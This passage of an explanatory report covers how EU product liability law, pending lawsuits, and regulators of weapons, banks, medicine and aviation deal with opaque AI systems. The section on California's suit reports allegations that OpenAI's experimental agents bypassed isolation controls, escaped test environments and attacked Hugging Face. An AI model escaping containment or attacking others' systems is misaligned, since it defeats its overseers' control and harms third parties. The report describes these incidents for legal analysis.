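The EU has made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since the 1980s. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

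A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the preamble, a company that designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" is still liable for any harm that results.

Proving a defect in a neural network could still be very difficult, so the directive helps claimants get evidence. If the patient in the X-ray example presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as a specialist's opinion that the tumour was visible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results for each type of scanner. The court can also require the developer to compile new documents from its records or present the evidence in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts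 can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

The directive also tells courts to presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
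| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for neural networks. The preamble's examples of complexity include machine learning and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". Claimants don't have to show how the system's characteristics make their case harder to prove.

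Suppose the developer's records show that the network missed 12 of 60 cancers on the hospital's type of scanner but only 3 of 60 on other types. If the patients were otherwise similar, about 3 of the 12 misses would have happened anyway, and the scanner caused about 9. The chance that the scanner caused this patient's missed cancer is therefore about 9 in 12, or 75%, so the patient can show a likely cause from error rates alone. The developer could respond that the patients were not similar, or that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

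The law firm Freshfields calls this last presumption "remarkably claimant-friendly" and sees a considerable risk that courts will rule proof excessively difficult just to avoid hearing complicated evidence. That could happen, but the presumption applies only after disclosure, the claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the defendant can still rebut the presumption. Without it, a developer could benefit in court from having built a system that nobody can explain.

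Opacity could still help a manufacturer through the "development risk" defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not by what the company knew, so the published research would count against the X-ray developer. A fault like emergent misalignment would be a harder case if it caused harm before anyone had reported it, because a few questions to the model would have revealed it but nobody had a reason to ask them. Courts will have to decide whether such a defect was discoverable. EU countries can remove the defence for particular types of product.

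The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, privacy violations or discrimination on their own, so it wouldn't help the investors in Bathaee's example or someone wrongly denied a loan because of a lender's model.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered more kinds of loss. It was for claims based on fault and would have applied to users of AI as well as developers. Its explanatory memorandum listed opacity, "the so-called 'black box' effect", among the features of AI that could make it difficult or prohibitively expensive for victims to identify who was liable and prove their case.

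Claimants would usually have had to prove fault themselves, although a court would have presumed it if the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. A second presumption covered the causal link between a person's fault and the system's output, which an opaque network can make hard to prove. Suppose a company neglects to check its training data, and its model then wrongly rejects an applicant. Even if the applicant proves both facts, it may be impossible to trace the rejection through the network to the bad data. Under certain conditions, the court would have presumed this link if it was reasonably likely, and the company could have tried to disprove it.

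In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with purely financial losses must therefore rely on national laws, which differ in how much they help claimants prove their case.

### Logs as evidence

An error rate can't show what happened in a particular case if nobody knows which version of a model was running. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, reports that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the configuration or the documents the service retrieved. The company that has to explain a decision may also depend on several suppliers for these details.

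If the investment fund in Bathaee's example had complete records and the original model, it could rerun the decision without the false statement and see whether the model would still have bought the shares. Kroll regards failing to make a system reproducible, when it ought to be, as another form of malpractice.

The Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to keep such records. According to the preamble, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. Leaving out the function to avoid creating evidence may therefore make a claim against the company easier to prove.

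### California's suit against OpenAI

A California case may test how courts apply foreseeability to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack by about 700 of the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

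California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any resulting profits.

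On 26 August, before the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It said it was introducing more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and additional monitoring. The statement isn't an admission of carelessness, and American courts generally don't accept later safety improvements as proof of carelessness.

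No court has ruled on the allegations. They concern what OpenAI knew and did, so the state can argue its case without explaining what happened inside the models. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes an earlier suit over ChatGPT, in which Florida claims negligence and also strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

California could use the 80 incidents as a plaintiff uses a dog's earlier bites, but their value as evidence depends on how many happened before July and how similar they were to the attack. If agents had already left test environments and tried to enter other organisations' computers, OpenAI would struggle to call the attack a surprise. If most of the incidents were minor or came later, the state would have to rely on a general warning that AI agents can do harm, and almost any accident is foreseeable when described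 that broadly.

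## How regulators of weapons, banks, medicine and aircraft treat opacity

Regulators have to decide in advance whether to allow an opaque system, whereas courts usually deal with one after it has hurt someone. Regulators can ask for trial results showing how the system performs, an explanation of how it works or why it gives the answers it does, or both. The US medical regulator relies mainly on performance. Bank supervisors and Europe's aviation regulator want both. Governments negotiating about autonomous weapons have not agreed on what to ask for.

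### Predictable weapons and understandable weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without an operator's intervention. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes two qualities that people want in such a weapon: predictability, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandability, meaning that it does so for reasons people can make sense of.

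A weapon can be understandable without being predictable, or the reverse, as with Schelling's model and lithium. For example, a drone that always flies towards the warmest object nearby would be easy to understand, but nobody could predict where it would go in a burning town.

Holland Michel also divides predictability into two kinds. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs as well as it did in testing. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. For example, past trials may give soldiers good reason to expect a small drone to map the inside of a building accurately within ten minutes, but they can't say which room the drone will enter first. Some operational unpredictability is unavoidable, because soldiers who could specify every movement in advance wouldn't need the drone to be autonomous.

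### What the Geneva text asks for

The main negotiations on these weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

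In the December 2025 version (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, 2025), the draft's central rule on prediction bans countries from using these weapons if "their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires in the circumstances. The paragraph containing the ban was still in the text in the final hours before adoption, when Türkiye's delegate cited it by number, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

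This rule is about a weapon's effects, so a commander could comply without knowing how the weapon recognises a target. Compliance also depends on where and when the attack takes place. A weapon that attacks any large metal vessel might be lawful in waters where only warships sail but unlawful in a busy shipping lane. The commander must limit the effects as well as anticipate them. An attack that the commander knows will destroy every vehicle in a valley, including the ambulances, is illegal even though its effects are predictable.

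The December text suggests restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Suppose a weapon carries two missiles and can operate for only 30 minutes inside a square five kilometres wide. Its commander can't predict what it will hit, but can be sure that it will fire at most twice and only inside that square. These restrictions limit the possible harm but don't make the attack lawful, since both missiles might hit civilian buses. Under the text, countries should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission by learning in the field, a concern similar to the French Constitutional Council's about algorithms that revise their own rules.

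A draft from July 2026 went further. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in it that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In their ordinary senses these words mean different things, as a weapon designed to attack tanks can illustrate.

| Requirement | What it asks | How the weapon could fail it |
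| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Before launch, the commander can say what the weapon will and won't attack | It hits tanks in every trial, but nobody knows how it will treat tractors |
| Reliability | The weapon does its job consistently | Everyone knows that it will miss one tank in three |
| Traceability | Investigators can later reconstruct what happened and who was responsible | It keeps no record of what its sensors detected |
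| Explainability | People can say why it took an object for a tank | Its records are complete, but nobody can tell which part of the image mattered |

Negotiators repeatedly added and removed the terms "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability", and the December version contains none of them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records participants' complaints that language agreed earlier on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without all four properties. This is clearly right about predictability and reliability, but traceability mostly helps after an attack. Explainability matters most when the battlefield differs from the test range, because someone who knows what the weapon responds to can judge which differences are dangerous.

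The July draft restored the language, but it probably did not survive in the form the ICRC supported. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation praised the draft's "prerequisites regarding reliability, predictability and traceability" and did not mention explainability. After the report's adoption, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. In October the law professor Rain Liivoja wrote that the group had repeatedly considered requiring these weapons to be "adequately predictable" but had failed to agree. According to Liivoja's abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), national policies on military AI largely avoid the term.

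When the group's chair presented the report in September, the chair described a weaker requirement, that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting, records this and Austria's complaint. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Türkiye had already said that the report creates no new legal obligations.

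The report's definition of an autonomous weapon also makes testing harder. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and lethally attack a target without intervention by its operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the combination may change from one attack to the next. If any of 20 sensors can work with any of five analysis programs and any of ten launchers, there are 1,000 possible weapons, and the one used in an attack may never have been tested.

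### The November 2026 conference

The treaty's parties met in November to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

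On 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an agreement, and left open whether it will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. For now, each country must apply the existing law of armed conflict to these weapons and decide for itself how much understanding of them the law requires.

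### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Military lawyers already face that decision, because many countries review the legality of new weapons before using them. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, set out ten questions about such reviews in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (June 2026). The most important is whether good test results are enough when nobody knows how the system reaches its answers. Boothby worries that a system may be "reaching those right answers for wrong reasons" and that the same logic could later produce a disastrous result.

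A network trained to recognise missile launchers might rely on freshly dug earth if nearly all the launchers in its training photographs stand beside it. The network could score 99% on similar photographs. If the enemy then stopped digging, it would miss the launchers. It would also mistake farm machinery next to a ditch for a launcher. The X-ray networks that recognised hospitals had a similar fault, but no patient was trying to exploit it. An enemy who discovers what a weapon responds to will hide that feature or build decoys that display it.

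Boothby leaves room for militaries to use unexplained systems. He expects countries to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, perhaps scored from zero to ten, and to set minimum scores in national policy. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most uses of force a high score. Testers would measure each system against the minimum. The proposal's weakness is the measurement, because the network in the freshly dug earth example would score well on tests. A minimum score would need to reflect how varied the tests were and what reviewers knew about the system's reasons.

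He also acknowledges that people make mistakes, but says others can identify, understand and learn from them, whereas with AI they may be unable to find out what went wrong promptly, or at all. That is a good argument for traceability, but officers can be as wrong about their own reasons as judges can, and investigators can rerun a well-recorded network.

Boothby wants testers to reproduce the data and tasks that a system will handle in use, and to check whether it warns its operator when something goes wrong. He writes that they must have a complete list of possible causes of failure, including hacking, bias and deception by the AI. No tester can be sure that such a list is complete, since nobody was looking for emergent misalignment, for example, before researchers came across it. The list is still useful as a minimum, and a reviewer can compensate for gaps by restricting where commanders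 may use the weapon.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood doubts that explainability deserves so much attention. He argues that it mainly helps the people who design and repair a system. It helps the soldiers who use the system much less, and may even lead them to trust it too much. The apartment-price experiment supports him, since people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes. But Boothby is asking what a legal reviewer needs before a weapon reaches any soldier, and a reviewer is closer to a designer than to a soldier.

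The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for evidence that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.

### Banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, to detect fraud and to estimate how much they could lose. Bank supervisors worry less about one bad loan than about a model error that affects thousands of loans at once.

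In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that shaped how banks check their models. Under this guidance, reviewers assess a model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose, and compare its predictions with what happened. They also keep monitoring the model, because markets and customers change. The reviewers should be people who did not build the model and who have enough authority to force changes.

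Comparing predictions with results works well for everyday losses. In a test that international banking rules introduced in 1996, a bank uses its model to estimate a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100, or two or three times in 250 trading days. Up to four times in 250 days puts the model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone, where the bank must hold more capital. If the days are independent, a correct model has an 89% chance of staying green for the year, but a model whose limit the bank exceeds on two days in 100 still has a 44% chance. Results from 250 calm days also provide little evidence of how the model would perform in a financial crisis, when it matters most, so reviewers have good reason to examine its assumptions as well.

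The 2011 guidance also covers purchased models whose code the bank cannot see. For these, the bank should rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the outputs with those of other models, and it is still responsible for the model.

US regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new version keeps the same basic approach and lets banks adjust their checks to a model's importance, but it excludes generative AI, so banks get the least guidance on the most opaque models they use.

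Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) explicitly covers AI in its Guideline E-23, which was published in September 2025 and takes effect on 1 May 2027. Federally regulated banks and insurers must keep track of their models, rate the risk of each, and check riskier models more thoroughly. Explainability is something to consider when building and reviewing a model, and how much it matters depends on the model's purpose. E-23 sets no minimum level of explainability that every model must reach. A bank could therefore reasonably accept an opaque network for sorting customers' emails but reject the same network for mortgage decisions.

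### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them neural networks that read scans. It asks manufacturers to describe their software but doesn't require them to explain what the weights do. The philosopher Alex John London defends roughly this approach.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device of its kind to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist interpreting the result. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. The device correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

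Those two figures let a clinic estimate how the device will perform on its patients. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 diabetic patients have more than mild disease. The device should find about 175 of them and miss 25, and it should send about 84 healthy patients to a specialist unnecessarily. The clinic can compare this with how many patients it would miss without the device, and it can do so without knowing anything about the network. The estimate assumes that the clinic's patients and cameras resemble those in the study.

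Many AI devices reach the market with less evidence. Under the FDA's most common procedure, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may involve testing it on stored images rather than new patients. Such a test can miss the fault that Zech and colleagues found, in which a network performs worse on images from unfamiliar hospitals. Because the FDA relies on performance, its review is weaker when the test covers a narrow range of hospitals.

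Under a 2016 American law, some programs that advise doctors don't count as medical devices, and so are exempt from FDA review, if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that recommends a drug and shows the guideline and test results behind the recommendation may qualify. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, however good its explanations are. In effect, a doctor's understanding can replace the evidence of performance that the FDA would otherwise review, but only for tasks where a doctor could realistically check the reasoning.

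Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which supervision of an AI system loosens as its record builds up. A pilot that began on 5 October 2026 lets a system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

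| Patients | What a physician does | Upper bound on the error rate at the end of the stage, if reviewers find no errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The last column uses the rule of three to give a 95% upper bound on the error rate. An error rate of 3% would be alarming for chemotherapy, but a wrong acne cream usually causes no more than a rash, and a physician can correct it. The figures assume that the physician notices every mistake, which is less likely after approving 90 sensible prescriptions in a row. They also cover only the types of patient seen so far. If none of the first 500 patients was pregnant, for example, the record provides no evidence about whether the system avoids the acne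 treatments that are ruled out in pregnancy.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can establish a rate that low, so regulators can't rely on a trial period like Utah's. For ordinary software, they instead examine how engineers wrote it. The engineers must trace each part of the code to a requirement and show that their tests ran that code.

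A neural network doesn't fit this scheme, because its weights come from training and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative that combines explainability with what it calls learning assurance. In November 2025, it proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications.

Learning assurance moves the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, the developer first defines the operating conditions, such as paved runways in daylight with visibility of at least five kilometres. The developer then has to show that the training and test images cover those conditions and that the two sets are separate. After training, the developer estimates how well the network will perform on new images and checks that small disturbances don't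 change its answers. The developer must also check the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, since rounding or compression may have altered it. For small networks, a mathematical proof like those for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system can supply part of this evidence.

EASA divides explainability according to who needs it. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to know why the network behaved as it did, and they have time to study it. A long explanation would be dangerous for a pilot on final approach, who needs something simple, such as an outline around the detected runway and a warning when the camera image is outside the conditions for which the developer tested the network.

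EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to open the black box far enough, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. For example, the aircraft could check the network's runway position against the satellite navigation system, and ignore the network if the two disagree. EASA's proposals concentrate on systems that assist people or work alongside them, and it has left the most autonomous systems for later.

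### Whether there is a pattern

The four fields differ in how much harm a failure can do, how easily regulators can gather test data, and whether anyone is trying to make the system fail.

| Field | Worst likely harm | Test data | Adversary | What regulators ask for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | Death or injury of patients, one at a time | Plentiful for common diseases | Rarely | Mostly performance |
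| Banks | Large financial losses, unfair refusals | Plentiful for ordinary days, scarce for crises | Fraudsters | Both, in proportion to risk |
| Aircraft | Hundreds of deaths in one accident | Far too little to measure catastrophic failure rates | Occasionally | Both |
| Autonomous weapons | Many deaths, possibly a wider war | Scarce, and battlefields change | Always | Not agreed |

The supply of test data explains more of the differences between regulators than the severity of harm does. Bank supervisors ask more about a model's reasoning than the FDA does, even though a missed tumour can kill someone and a refused loan usually doesn't. The FDA can ask for a trial with hundreds of patients whose true condition doctors can establish, but EASA can't ask for a billion flight hours. When regulators can't rely on trials, they look for evidence about design, data and assumptions.

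Test data are even weaker evidence when an enemy or fraudster can choose the system's next input. By this reasoning, regulators should require the most understanding for autonomous weapons, and the July draft did include such a requirement. It was probably dropped, which has more to do with consensus voting and military rivalry than with any judgment that tests are enough. Bank rules also exist because customers refused credit have a legal right to reasons, which a lender can't give without knowing something about its model.

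Four fields are too few to establish a pattern, and other explanations could fit them. Comparisons within a field are better evidence, because the regulator stays the same. OSFI expects more thorough checks of riskier models, EASA began with systems that leave people in charge, and Utah restricted its pilot program to mild drugs and loosened supervision only as results came in. In each case the regulator asked for more evidence, or allowed less freedom, as the possible harm increased.

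These regulators also want only a limited understanding of a model. Bank reviewers ask why a model's assumptions suit its purpose, and EASA asks which conditions the training data cover. A developer can answer both questions without knowing what each weight in a network does, and none of the regulators asks for that. Boothby's worry about wrong reasons is harder to settle this way, because a developer can document every photograph of a missile launcher without noticing that they all include freshly dug earth.
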